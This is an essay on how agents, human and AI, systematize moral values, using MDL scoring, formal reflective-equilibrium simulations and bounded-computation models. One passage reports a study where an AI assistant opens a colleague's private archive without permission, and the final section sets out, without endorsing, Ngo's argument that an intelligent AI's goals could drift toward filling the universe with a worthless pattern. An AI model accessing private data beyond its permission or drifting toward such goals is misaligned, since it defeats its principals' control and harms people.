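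Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new acts. If right acts had nothing in common that could be described without using moral terms, nobody could work out from the examples how to apply the word to new acts. Since people do apply it to new acts, and often agree, there must be a pattern, and a statement of that pattern would be a moral principle.

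Particularists can reply that people learn from examples how a feature can matter, without learning a rule for how it always matters. Someone who has borrowed, lent and lost many books knows why the theft matters, and may recognize other complications that no one has warned them about.

Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that values an agent can extend to new cases follow a pattern, their argument gives no reason to expect that someone could state that pattern in a few principles. It could take a very long description. English grammar has a pattern that people can learn from examples, since speakers constantly produce sentences that nobody has said before and others understand them. Yet reference grammars that try to describe it run to well over a thousand pages.

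The assistant could continue from examples in this way by comparing the tablets with the surprise party and with the plan to stop eating. The tablets are more like the plan to stop eating because both secrets concern a resident's health, so the assistant tells the son. It needs no table, weights or general principle to do this, only a sense of which similarities matter. Another assistant might find it more important that neither the tablets nor the party was an emergency, and keep quiet. Judging by similarity therefore leaves some freedom, as the weights did, but it still extends old values to a new case.

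The philosopher Patricia Marino defends a method much like this one. In *Moral Coherence and Principle Pluralism* (2014), Marino argues that the traditional methods of making moral views coherent are biased against people with many principles, because they require principles to be as few and as simple as possible. Marino would require only case consistency. Stephen Holland, in a review of Marino's *Moral Reasoning in a Pluralistic World*, explains this as the requirement that people judge two cases differently if and only if there is a morally relevant difference between them. An assistant who told the relative about the plan to stop eating should also tell the son about the tablets, or be able to explain what makes the tablets different.

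Marino also disputes the view, often defended by analogy with science, that having few and simple principles is a guide to the truth. Scientists can prefer a unified theory because it explains more. But if people value many different things in many different ways, Marino argues, nobody can know whether a more unified moral theory explains more or merely leaves something out. According to a review of Marino's book *Moral Reasoning in a Pluralistic World*, Marino cites empirical research to support the claim that people do value in this way, and thinks it best explains how widely they disagree.

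Someone who believes in a single basic value could answer that a moral theory should correct how people value things, not copy it. That is a serious reply if the question is which moral theory is true. It is weaker as a prediction about an agent, since the agent's values would not change just because a simpler theory was true.

According to Holland, Marino also thinks people ought to bring about a world with as few moral dilemmas as possible. The care home could ask residents on arrival whether staff may discuss their medicines with their families. The assistant would then face fewer conflicts and could keep all twenty rules unchanged.

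### Reasons for priorities

To conclude that new cases lead to few principles, we need a further premise, and Sayre-McCord's account of moral theories suggests what it is. Sayre-McCord calls a moral theory coherent if its principles never conflict, it answers every moral question it recognizes as legitimate, and justification links all its principles together. This sense of "coherent" does not refer to expected utility.

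A ranking or a set of weights can give the assistant answers without conflicts, but not a justification. With a bare priority rule, the assistant knows that protection comes before confidence but not why. If it finds a reason, such as that both rules exist for the good of residents, that reason becomes the basic principle and the two rules follow from it. Sayre-McCord concludes that a theory that meets all three conditions must in effect have a single first principle.

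So the missing premise is that the agent wants a reason for every priority. Wanting reasons may not make its values simple, because a single first principle can contain any number of clauses about when to do what. The agent must also prefer its reasons to be few or short. In a reply to another comment, Ngo considered replacing simplicity with "well-foundedness", the ability to derive everything from a small set of premises, which comes close to combining these requirements.

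Some philosophers hold that people ought to want reasons of this kind. Ronald Dworkin argued that people have a responsibility to fit the judgements they act on into a coherent programme, and Peter Geach feared that anything less would make people lax. Sayre-McCord agrees that the correct moral theory may be coherent, but argues that insisting on coherence in the theories people use now will make those theories wrong. People may not yet know the higher principles that would settle every conflict, so they would have to impose artificial ones. He thinks they should act on principles that are consistent and plausible, and leave the remaining questions open. On this view the assistant can answer the son tonight, with reasons, and not decide about the other pairs of rules until they conflict.

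People differ in how much they want reasons. The comment thread that discussed chess also quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people stories in which someone breaks a taboo without hurting anyone. In one, a man has sex with a dead chicken and then eats it. Haidt interviewed students at the University of Pennsylvania and working-class adults outside a McDonald's a few blocks away. The adults often judged an act wrong and then stared in disbelief when Haidt asked why, while the students justified their answers easily. The students were as likely as anyone to say the acts would bother them, but many set this aside because nobody had been harmed. They were the only one of Haidt's twelve groups in which a majority, 73%, tolerated what the man did with the chicken.

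Haidt wrote the stories to surprise people, so most of those interviewed were probably judging a new kind of case. The adults outside the McDonald's could judge it without being able to state a principle. The students did use a principle, but they may well have learned it long before the interviews, at a university where people expect to justify their opinions.

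## A moral theory scored by its length

Haidt's students could have kept their principle and treated the dead chicken as an exception. That would have made their values longer to state, and a method from statistics measures how much longer.

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen published the first version of this method, called minimum description length (MDL), in 1978. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes the best theory of some data as the one that minimizes the sum of two lengths in bits: the length of the theory, and the length of the data when described with the theory's help. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) writes this sum as *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*), where *M* is the theory and *D* the data. The first term covers the regularity the theory captures, and the second covers the noise. Adding detail to a theory lengthens the first term but usually shortens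 the second. Many later versions of MDL use a single code, but the two-part version is more useful here because it keeps principles and exceptions separate.

### Two hundred judgements

Suppose an agent has judged each of 200 acts to be right or wrong. Given a numbered list of the acts, it can record its judgements in 200 bits, one for each act. It may be able to save bits by stating some principles and then listing the acts they get wrong. Listing an act is enough to reverse the principles' verdict on it, because there are only two possible verdicts.

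Theory A has one principle, that an act is wrong if it leaves people worse off. If the principle uses four concepts at ten bits each, it takes 40 bits. Its verdicts differ from the agent's on 30 of the acts. Theory B has four principles, against deceiving, stealing, breaking promises and causing injury, and an act is wrong if it violates any of them. If each principle uses three concepts, the four together take 120 bits. Theory B's verdicts differ from the agent's on only 4 acts.

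The agent also has to say how many exceptions there are and which acts they are. The number can be anything from 0 to 200, so stating it takes log<sub>2</sub>(201), or about 7.7 bits. There are about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup> ways to choose 30 acts from 200, so identifying theory A's exceptions takes another 118.3 bits. Theory B has only 4 exceptions, which leaves 64,684,950 possible sets, and identifying the right one takes 25.9 bits. The totals are 40 + 7.7 + 118.3 = 166 bits for A and 120 + 7.7 + 25.9 = 153.6 bits for B, which is shorter overall because stating its principles takes 80 more bits than stating A's but identifying its exceptions takes about 92 fewer.

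The result depends on how many judgements the agent has made. This table gives the totals in bits, assuming that A is wrong about 15% of the acts and B is wrong about 2%, however many judgements there are.

| Method | 100 judgements | 200 judgements | 2,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 100 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Theory A, one principle | 104 | 166 | 1,265 |
| Theory B, four principles | 139 | 154 | 410 |

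With 100 judgements, neither theory shortens the description. With 2,000, B's description is 855 bits shorter than A's, because the principles take the same number of bits however many acts they cover, while the exceptions take more as the number of judgements grows. A preference for short descriptions can therefore favour several principles over one. If people's judgements depend on many different things, as Ross and Marino believe, the shortest description of a large number of those judgements will probably contain many principles. A single principle gives a shorter description if it makes few enough mistakes. With only 4 exceptions, theory A would take 74 bits for 200 judgements.

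### The price of overriding a judgement

MDL on its own never changes a judgement, because theory A and its list of exceptions together reproduce all 200 of the agent's judgements exactly. Value systematization does change some judgements. A person who becomes a utilitarian stops believing "it was wrong to tell that useful lie", rather than keeping it on a list of exceptions.

To represent this, suppose the agent can give up a judgement that doesn't fit its theory, but doing so adds *p* bits to the theory's score. The value of *p* then measures the agent's conservatism in the same units as simplicity. If the agent gives up all its exceptions, theory A scores 40 + 30*p* bits and theory B scores 120 + 4*p*, plus 7.7 bits each to say that no exceptions remain. A's principles are 80 bits shorter, but the agent has to give up 26 more judgements, so A has the lower score only if *p* is below 80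 ÷ 26, or about 3.1 bits.

The agent could also drop all its principles and permit everything. That takes no bits to state, but if it originally judged 100 of the 200 acts wrong, it must override all 100 judgements.

| Price per judgement | Permit everything | Theory A, 30 overridden | Theory B, 4 overridden | Theory B, 4 exceptions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | **58** | 63 | 130 | 154 |
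| 2 bits | 208 | **108** | 136 | 154 |
| 5 bits | 508 | 198 | **148** | 154 |
| 8 bits | 808 | 288 | 160 | **154** |

An agent with almost no conservatism ends up with no morality, as Ngo's critic warned. Between about 0.6 and 3.1 bits, the agent adopts the single principle and overrides whatever conflicts with it. Between 3.1 and 6.5 bits, it adopts four principles and gives up four judgements. Above 6.5 bits, it keeps those four judgements as exceptions, as MDL would. Agents that agree about all 200 acts and use the same concepts can therefore end up with quite different values if some are more reluctant than others to change their minds.

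More experience makes the single principle harder to adopt. With 2,000 judgements, A requires 260 more overrides than B, so it now scores better only if each override adds less than about 0.3 bits.

Real people don't give every judgement the same weight. Suppose the agent would give up most judgements to save 2 bits each, but would accept a thousand extra bits to keep its belief that framing an innocent person is wrong. Listing one exception takes only 7.6 more bits, so the agent gets the lowest total, about 113 bits, by adopting theory A, overriding 29 judgements and keeping that one. Many people who call themselves utilitarians seem to hold a view like this.

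### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

John Rawls called the process of adjusting principles and judgements to each other reflective equilibrium, and the idea goes back to Nelson Goodman. A person starts with some judgements, looks for principles that account for them, revises the judgements that don't fit, revises the principles again, and continues until the two agree. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns this description into a model that a computer can run.

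The model starts with a fixed set of sentences, their negations and the logical relations among them. The agent's commitments are the sentences it accepts, and its theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles. Three measures, each between 0 and 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. In the formulas, *n* is the number of sentences, not counting negations.

- Account is how well the theory fits the agent's current commitments. It equals 1 − (*d*/*n*)<sup>2</sup>, where *d* increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which the agent has no view.
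- Systematicity is high when a few principles have many consequences. It equals 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*m*)<sup>2</sup>, where *k* is the number of principles and *m* is the number of sentences they imply, including themselves.
- Faithfulness is how far the agent has kept its original commitments. It equals 1 − (*d*/*n*)<sup>2</sup>, where *d* is the number of original commitments it has reversed or abandoned. New commitments cost nothing.

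The overall score is a weighted average of the three. The agent first holds its commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the highest score, then holds the theory fixed and chooses the best commitments. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. The process always ends because the score rises with every change and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

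*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) gives a small example based on the trolley problem. An agent believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and that a bystander must not push someone in front of a trolley to save five. A fourth sentence can serve as a principle: one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle implies the verdicts on framing and pushing but contradicts the verdict on diverting. The scores below use weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

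| Theory | View on diverting the trolley | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three verdicts themselves | Permitted | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.909 |
| The general principle | Permitted | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| The general principle | Forbidden | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

The agent adopts the general principle even though it doesn't fit all three verdicts perfectly. It then changes its mind about diverting the trolley, accepts the principle as a commitment, and stops there. This is a small example of value systematization, including the step that MDL leaves out, in which the principle overrides an earlier verdict.

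That change of mind depends on the weights. Once the agent has accepted the principle, reversing the verdict on diverting raises account by a sixteenth and lowers faithfulness by a sixteenth, so the reversal improves the overall score only if account has more weight than faithfulness. With weights of 0.10 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.35 for faithfulness, the agent would adopt the principle but still believe that the bystander may divert the trolley. Its theory would then have an exception, much like that of an agent that puts a high penalty on overriding judgements.

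### Where the simulated agents end up

Beisbart and colleagues tried four sets of starting commitments on a structure of seven sentences, with weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. In all four cases, the agent ended with one principle and commitments that matched its consequences exactly. In one case, the agent started with five commitments, none of which implied another. It adopted two principles and reversed one commitment to fit them. It then dropped one principle, because the gain in systematicity outweighed the loss in account, and finally abandoned the commitment that only the dropped principle had supported.

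They also ran the procedure from 500 random starting points. In 95% of the runs, the agent reached a combination with the highest possible score. In 75% of those successful runs, its theory and commitments matched exactly.

The tendency to end with one principle comes partly from how the model measures systematicity. In his doctoral thesis, *Virtuously Circular*, Freivogel (2023) points out that any theory with a single principle gets a perfect score of 1 for systematicity, even if that principle implies nothing but itself. He also proves that if faithfulness has no weight, every best-scoring combination consists of one principle and its consequences. That principle can be any that is consistent with the fixed logical relations, and the agent's original views make no difference to which combinations are best.

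MDL avoids this problem because a principle that covers only one case takes far more bits to state than it saves. MDL also measures the length of each principle, whereas the model only counts them. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest leaving complicated sentences out of the set from which the agent chooses its principles.

Other weights can lead to more than one principle. In one of Freivogel's examples, the agent ended with a single principle when the weights were around 0.26 for account, 0.62 for systematicity and 0.12 for faithfulness. With weights around 0.43, 0.13 and 0.44, an agent with the same starting commitments ended with two principles and kept more of its original views. Freivogel repeated the test with 500 random starting points, using the weights that favour faithfulness over account. The agent still found a best-scoring combination 97.8% of the time, but its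 theory and commitments matched exactly in only 5.1% of those cases.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model, two of which use unsquared penalties. For those two, according to the report's *Summary*, if account outweighs faithfulness, the theory and commitments match exactly in every best-scoring combination, and if faithfulness outweighs account, the agent keeps all its original commitments. The results across the four versions depended so heavily on the weights and starting points that they drew no general conclusion about which version was best.

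Some of this simplification might be mere tidying. An agent could find the smallest set of its original commitments that implies the rest and call those its principles, without giving up any of them. Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compared the model with this kind of tidying in 11,250 simulated set-ups. With one set of weights, the model's theories were about as simple as the tidied ones, and with another they were simpler. The model generally did better than tidying when account and systematicity had a lot of weight.

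If systematizing led everyone to the same values, we could predict an agent's final values without knowing much about where it started. Freivogel's paper on convergence tested this with 13,000 random logical structures and two agents in each. Of the 26,000 agents, 13,621 could reach at least one best-scoring combination in which theory and commitments matched exactly, and 10,440 of those could reach only one. In 2,444 pairs, both agents had a single such endpoint, but they shared it in only 648 pairs, about 27%.

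The agents did become more similar. Among pairs of agents that both reached an exact match, 7% had compatible commitments at the start and 31% did at the end. Freivogel thinks the preference for systematic theories explains the increase, because it leaves fewer theories to choose from. In another test, Freivogel tried every possible set of starting commitments in each of 30 structures. Typically, about 870 of these sets led to an exact match, but they reached only about 22 different endpoints. Even so, no individual question was settled, because in every structure each sentence was accepted at one endpoint and denied at another.

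Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model and also found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a few equilibria, even though each agent was certain to reach one. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe a later study by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which agents told each other how they had classified particular cases. The more the agents communicated, the more likely they were to settle on the same principle. Freivogel's agents never communicated, so his figures may understate how much agreement real people would reach.

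These agents are highly idealized. Freivogel's random structures contain no moral content, and most of the simulations use only seven sentences. A reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem uses 25 sentences, and with that many, the original procedure would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at every revision. The simulations are therefore better evidence about how simplicity and conservatism interact than about how many principles a real person would end up with.

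### The choice of language

The 154 bits for theory B depend on the agent's concepts. Suppose the agent has no concept of a promise and must build one from three others. If only one of B's principles mentions promises, that principle takes 50 bits instead of 30, and B's total rises to 174 bits. Theory A, at 166, would then be the shorter description of the 200 judgements. With 2,000 judgements, the extra 20 bits would barely reduce B's lead of 855 bits. The agent's concepts therefore matter most when it has few judgements to describe, though they may also change as it learns.

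A sufficiently contrived language can make any description short. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* points out that someone who chooses a model to suit the data can always describe that data in one bit, but the model will be terrible at predicting anything else. The agent could define a one-bit code to mean "exactly these 200 judgements", but the code would give it no guidance about the 201st act. To prevent this, the agent or its designer has to choose the language before looking at the judgements. Even then, a society's language will probably have short words for whatever its people already care about.

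### Is a shorter theory a reason to change one's mind?

Suppose the agent learns that theory A would describe its values in 48 bits if it gave up 30 judgements. It could reasonably answer that it was not trying to save bits. MDL is a method for choosing among descriptions, and according to *Computational Mechanics*, Rissanen did not regard description length as a measure of evidential support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* draws a similar distinction in ethics between judgements, which express a person's moral outlook, and principles, which are candidate representations of it. On that view, the 30 conflicting judgements are evidence that theory A represents the agent's outlook poorly, and the obvious remedy is a better theory.

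People sometimes treat judgements that don't fit a pattern as mistakes, and they can be right to. Someone who estimates the areas of twenty rectangular fields by eye, and finds that length times width agrees with eighteen of the estimates, should distrust the other two. But each field has an actual area, which the person was trying to estimate. If there are no moral facts, the agent needs another reason to give up a judgement, such as discovering that it made the judgement in anger, or needing other people to be able to predict its actions.

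A preference for short descriptions can still affect the agent's future judgements, even if the agent never gives up an old one. The list of exceptions covers only acts the agent has already judged, so the agent has only the principles to guide it on a new act. A neural network's bias towards simple functions might lead it to extend what it has learned in a similar way. If the error rates stay the same, an agent that relies on theory A will judge about 15% of new cases differently than it otherwise would have, and one that relies on theory B about 2%.

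## A deliberator with little time and memory

Theory A takes only 40 bits to state, but using it can take a long time. An agent that asks whether an act leaves people worse off must work out whom the act affects and how. Applying a rule against breaking promises takes much less work. The bit count also leaves out how much an agent can keep in mind while it reasons. Limits on memory, time and explicit reasoning are all forms of bounded computation, but they push an agent's values in different directions.

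Suppose the care-home assistant has a single principle, to do whatever leaves residents best off, and twenty stored rules. Applying the principle takes 1,000 steps of reasoning, and applying a rule takes 10. The rules settle 95% of the cases the assistant meets. Each rule takes 30 bits to store, and the principle takes 40.

| What the assistant stores | Memory | Average steps per case | Cases with no answer |
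|---|---|---|---|
| The principle | 40 bits | 1,000 | None |
| Twenty rules | 600 bits | 10 | 5% |
| Twenty rules, with the principle as a fallback | 640 bits | 59.5 | None |

The average of 59.5 steps is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000, assuming the assistant can tell at once whether a rule settles the case. An assistant with very little memory would keep only the principle, while one with little time would also store the rules, using sixteen times the memory to decide about seventeen times as fast.

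A deadline has a different effect from a limit on the average number of steps per case. If the son is waiting at the door and the assistant has only 500 steps, it cannot apply the principle. It could work out beforehand what the principle implies about medicines and store the answer as a twenty-first rule. That takes 1,000 steps once and 30 bits of memory, and each later case takes 10 steps. Scarce time therefore gives an agent a reason to store more rules, even if it has only one principle.

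### Stored rules and forgotten reasons

The stored rules are strategies, so the assistant still has only one value. The rules are systematic because the assistant could derive them again from the principle, but storing them saves no memory.

Ngo used to think of value systematization as a trade-off between simplicity and speed, because working out what to do from a very general value takes a lot of computation. He now prefers to contrast simplicity with conservatism, for two reasons. First, an agent can spread that computation over many actions by storing instrumental goals and pursuing them by default, as utilitarians usually do. Second, unsystematic values can also be slow to apply. His example is religious scholars who endlessly debate how each rule in the Bible or Torah applies to modern life.

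The table supports the first reason. Whether the second holds depends on what an agent does when no rule covers a case. If an assistant with only rules debates each such case for 3,000 steps, its average rises to 159.5 steps, and adding the principle saves time. If it tosses a coin instead, adding the principle slows it down. So the general principle saves time only for an agent that would otherwise deliberate at length over the cases its rules don't cover.

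Caching can also increase the number of things an agent values. An assistant that forgets why it stored a rule may start following the rule for its own sake, and an assistant that started with one value could end up with twenty. Ngo notes that an agent that caches strategies and forgets to update them can appear to have systematized its values, though the cached strategies may be more complicated than the original values and cover fewer situations.

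Limited computation can lead an agent to drop a value entirely. The commenter who argued with Ngo about general principles imagined a psychopath who loves money and power, and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. The thrill never outweighs the consequences of the killing, so considering it wastes effort, and the psychopath does better to stop wanting it. If an agent spends 10 steps per decision on each of thirty values, and twelve of them never change a decision, dropping those twelve saves 120 steps each time. But the other eighteen become no broader, and the commenter agreed that this is not how people get from a set of duties to utilitarianism. Dropping values is also risky in new situations, since a value that never affected a decision in the care home might have mattered during a fire.

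### Paying less attention to the situation

An agent can also save effort by letting its actions depend less on the situation. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, call this policy compression. A policy gives the probability π(*a*|*s*) of taking each action *a* in each situation *s*. Its complexity is the average number of bits of information about the situation that the agent uses in choosing an action:

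*I*(*S*; *A*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*s*) Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π(*a*|*s*) log<sub>2</sub> [π(*a*|*s*) / *P*(*a*)]

Here *P*(*s*) is how often the situation occurs, and *P*(*a*) is how often the agent takes the action across all situations. An agent that behaves the same way everywhere uses zero bits. If there is a limit on the number of bits, the policy that earns the most reward has the form

π(*a*|*s*) ∝ *P*(*a*) × *e*<sup>β*Q*(*s*, *a*)</sup>

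where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward and β is larger when the agent can use more information. The agent starts from how often it takes each action in general, then adjusts for the situation as far as its limit allows.

Suppose relatives ask the assistant three equally common kinds of question. Telling the truth is right for the first two, and keeping quiet is right for the third. A right response earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing.

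| Information used | Right on the first two kinds | Right on the third kind | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| 0.20 bits | 93% | 53% | 80% |
| 0.92 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the middle row, *e*<sup>β</sup> is 4. If it falls to 2 or below, the best policy is to tell the truth every time, even for the third kind of question.

Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people recruited online. In each round, a participant saw one of three images and pressed one of three keys, learning by trial and error which key earned a reward. In one task, two of the images had the same best key. Participants had two seconds to respond in one part and one second in the other. With less time, their policies became less complex and they earned less. When they saw the third image, they more often pressed the key that worked for the other two, but their mistakes on those two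 images did not increase significantly. A standard learning model without a limit on information does not predict this pattern.

In another task, some images had two keys that always earned a reward, and people slightly preferred the one that also worked for every other image. This preference for generality did not reduce their reward. The experiment did not separate the effect of time pressure on what people learned from its effect on how they used what they had learned, and pressing keys for points is very different from moral judgement.

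A simple policy is also different from a simple set of values. An assistant may have twenty values and still answer every awkward question with "You'd have to ask her", which requires no information about the situation. An assistant that values only residents' welfare may need a lot of information, because the best answer depends on the resident, the relative and the secret. So limited attention may push an agent away from utilitarianism and towards fixed habits.

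Such a limit also does not simplify everything equally. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) trained simulated agents to cross small grids containing holes or a cliff, and penalized them for complex policies. Agents with a stronger penalty behaved more uniformly over most of the grid but still distinguished between situations near the hazards, where mistakes lost a lot of reward. When they trained agents on twenty layouts in turn, those with stronger penalties lost less reward at each change of layout but earned less by the end of each one. The smaller losses are partly misleading, because agents with very strong penalties learned so slowly that they were still improving when the layout changed.

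### Moral rules as shortcuts

Some psychologists think that human morality has the same structure as the last row of the assistant's first table. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that the ideal answer to a moral question is whatever the people affected would agree to if they could bargain properly. Bargaining over everything would take too long, so people use shortcuts, such as following a rule, adding up everyone's welfare or imagining how the negotiation would go.

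Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They suggest scoring an outcome by multiplying together the gains to everyone affected, compared with no agreement, and then subtracting a penalty for the effort of reaching the decision. Suppose the penalty is 1 for following a rule and 5 for simulating a negotiation. In a routine case involving two people, both methods might give each person a gain of 3, so the rule scores 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 and the simulation scores 3 × 3 − 5 = 4. In an unusual case, the simulation might find an arrangement that the rule would miss and that gives each person a gain of 4. The simulation then scores 4 × 4 − 5 = 11, so it is worth the extra effort.

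The researchers tested four language models on 240 stories about AI agents. Following the obvious rule was best for everyone in half of the stories, and breaking it was best in the other half, the harder cases. In one of the harder cases, an AI assistant can save a project and its colleagues' jobs by retrieving a work email from the private archive of someone it can't reach. Models told to follow rules wrote short answers but did badly on the harder cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the most. Models told to choose a method based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake were in between on both accuracy and length.

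The researchers decided which answers were correct by asking what would benefit everyone involved, a standard that favours simulated bargaining. Someone who thinks an AI should never open a private archive without permission would judge the opposite answer correct in the email case. The experiment supports the claim that choosing between methods can save effort more strongly than the claim that the resulting answers are right.

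Even if people's rules are shortcuts to an ideal agreement, the people who follow them may not value that agreement. Someone can learn a rule from their parents and never ask what it is for. Critics of the theory have also pointed out that another ideal, such as producing the best consequences, could explain many of the same rules. Limited time can explain why an agent with a general principle also needs rules, but not which principle it has, or whether it has one.

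There is some evidence that people treat moral rules partly as strategies. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave people thirteen dilemmas in a row and told them the outcome of each choice. For one group, breaking a rule to get a better expected result always turned out well, and following the rule turned out badly. The share who chose to break the rule rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last. For another group the outcomes were reversed, and the share fell from 56% to 44%. Many participants seemed to learn how far to trust rules in general, not just which actions to repeat.

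Rules can also give better results than calculation. Maier and colleagues note that nobody can work out all the consequences of a real decision, so an agent that takes 1,000 steps to apply its principle may still get the wrong answer.

In some studies, people made fewer utilitarian choices in dilemmas when they also had to remember a pattern of dots or a string of digits, although *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes the effect as disputed. If a shortage of mental resources led people to use a single principle, the memory task should have made them more utilitarian. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computational capacity alone does not determine which moral process people use.

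### A narrow channel from evolution

One writer suggested online in 2026 that human values are simple because of how the brain is built. The writer argued that evolution can't specify everything a person should want, so inborn drives have to influence the rest of the brain through a channel that carries little information. Human values should therefore vary along only a few dimensions.

If people's values have few dimensions, they would be much easier to infer from behaviour. Using a published formula, the author estimated that learning values with 1,000 dimensions would take at least 20 billion examples of expert behaviour, and that a low-dimensional version would take about one two-hundredth as many. The author was confident that the low-dimensional version would take fewer examples, but not about the numbers.

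One reply was that the narrow channel may have no effect of its own, because any effective learning algorithm needs a strong bias towards simplicity anyway. Another point in the reply was that a simple reward can teach complicated values if the learner's experience is complicated. For example, a child born with only a desire for approval could grow up to value thousands of different things if its village had thousands of unconnected customs. A short description of the inborn reward therefore puts no useful limit on how long a description of the adult's values must be.

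A representation with few dimensions can also need a long description. Another participant observed that a language model may represent "elephant" along a single direction, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The number is useful only to a system that already has the concept.

### Why people simplify their morality

The computer engineer Wei Dai offered four possible explanations for why people simplify their values:

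- People want to reason about their values explicitly, so they have to put them into words or symbols. They can reason with only so many of these at once.
- Moral philosophers compete for status, and their peers judge their theories partly by how simple they are and how many intuitions they fit.
- In everyday life, people compete to show that they hold values their community approves of, which is easier if those values are clear and not too complicated.
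- Simplicity works well as a guide to beliefs about the world, and people may apply it to values out of habit, whether or not it makes sense there.

Of the four explanations, only the first depends on limited computation, and unlike scarce time, it favours fewer principles. The assistant can follow twenty rules without listing them. But if it has to defend a decision aloud to the son, three principles are much easier to handle than twenty rules and the 190 priorities among them.

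When Dai raised the question in an earlier post, a commenter replied that people keep their old, complicated reasons for acting and only claim to hold simple theories, which help them win arguments and allies. Dai thought that people's intuitions and actions do move towards a theory once they adopt it. The commenter agreed, but thought that intuitions and actions don't move very far. If that is right, utilitarians' stated values are much simpler than the values that guide most of what they do.

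Dai also suggested that people may accept the first theory that fits their intuitions well enough. The theory then changes those intuitions, so the next theory they consider fits less well. An agent without enough time to compare every theory before adopting one might become a utilitarian or an egoist depending on which theory it read about first.

Culture also makes a difference. The psychologists Joe Henrich, Steve Heine and Ara Norenzayan reviewed dozens of studies and found that people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies are psychologically unusual. Haidt links this finding to his students' readiness to justify their verdicts on the man and the chicken. He says people from these societies tend to see separate objects where others see relationships, and that this may be why Western philosophers such as Kant and Mill built moralities out of universal rules.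 The *Analects* of Confucius instead collects sayings and stories about particular relationships, and Haidt thinks no single rule could replace them.

The writer David Chapman makes a related claim about religion. He argues that people in a traditional culture follow customs without a system of reasons. Religious fundamentalists built such systems to answer secular critics who kept asking why, and so became modern while defending tradition.

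These are broad generalizations, and plenty of short moral codes exist outside the modern West, such as the Ten Commandments, though the Bible also contains many more rules. But if the habit of systematizing varies as much as Haidt suggests, a universal limit on human memory can't by itself explain the habit. People also need some reason to state their values and defend them.

### A machine with ample memory

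Dai was unsure how any of these explanations would apply to AI. A modern machine, at least, has little need to simplify to save storage, since a million rules of 30 bits each would take up less than four megabytes. Time still matters, because computation costs money and users don't like to wait. But scarce time favours storing rules, and faster hardware would weaken that pressure too. In the experiment by Levine and colleagues, choosing between rules and bargaining seemed to help the smallest model most.

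A machine also needs less help with explicit reasoning. It could write down thirty values with their weights and add up the scores for every option without losing track. But if people have to check its reasons, their limits matter again, and its developers may reward it for giving reasons short enough to follow. It might then learn to explain itself with a few principles while still acting on all thirty values, much as Dai's critic thinks people do.

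The argument about a narrow channel applies least clearly to AI systems, because their engineers don't have to copy the brain's layout. Its author accepted this, and thought that the values of an AI without such a channel might be harder to infer than a person's. The reply to the argument does apply to AI, since an artificial learner also needs a bias towards simplicity, however much memory it has.

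A machine working alone has no obvious equivalent of competition for status, but it could acquire the human habit of systematizing without sharing any of the causes. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it written by educated people who were expected to justify their opinions. A model that imitates these people may look for one principle behind many duties because they did, even though it could easily remember every duty separately.

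## A mind whose concepts improve

The agents so far have kept the same concepts while revising their values. A mind that is becoming more intelligent also acquires better concepts, and in 2024 Ngo set out an argument that this could simplify what it wants:

1. Intelligence is largely the ability to find patterns, and a pattern lets a mind store the same information in fewer bits. So as a mind becomes more intelligent, it compresses its representations.
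2. A mind has to represent its goals somehow, so it compresses those too.
3. The simplest goals apply everywhere, and an agent can score them by adding up many small, separate parts of the world.
4. So the goals of a very intelligent AI will drift towards filling the universe with some tiny pattern that is worth nothing to people.

Ngo presented this argument as a version of Yudkowsky's thinking that he wished he'd had in mind a few years earlier. He did not endorse it, and he raised objections to it in a second post.

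The third step depends on what Ngo calls decomposability. An agent that wants molecules of a certain shape can count them in each region of space and add the counts. Freedom and justice don't decompose this way, since nobody could measure how much of either is in a volume a few nanometres across. Wanting the molecules everywhere may also be simpler than wanting them only in one room, because the limited goal needs the concept of a room, which has many unclear edge cases.

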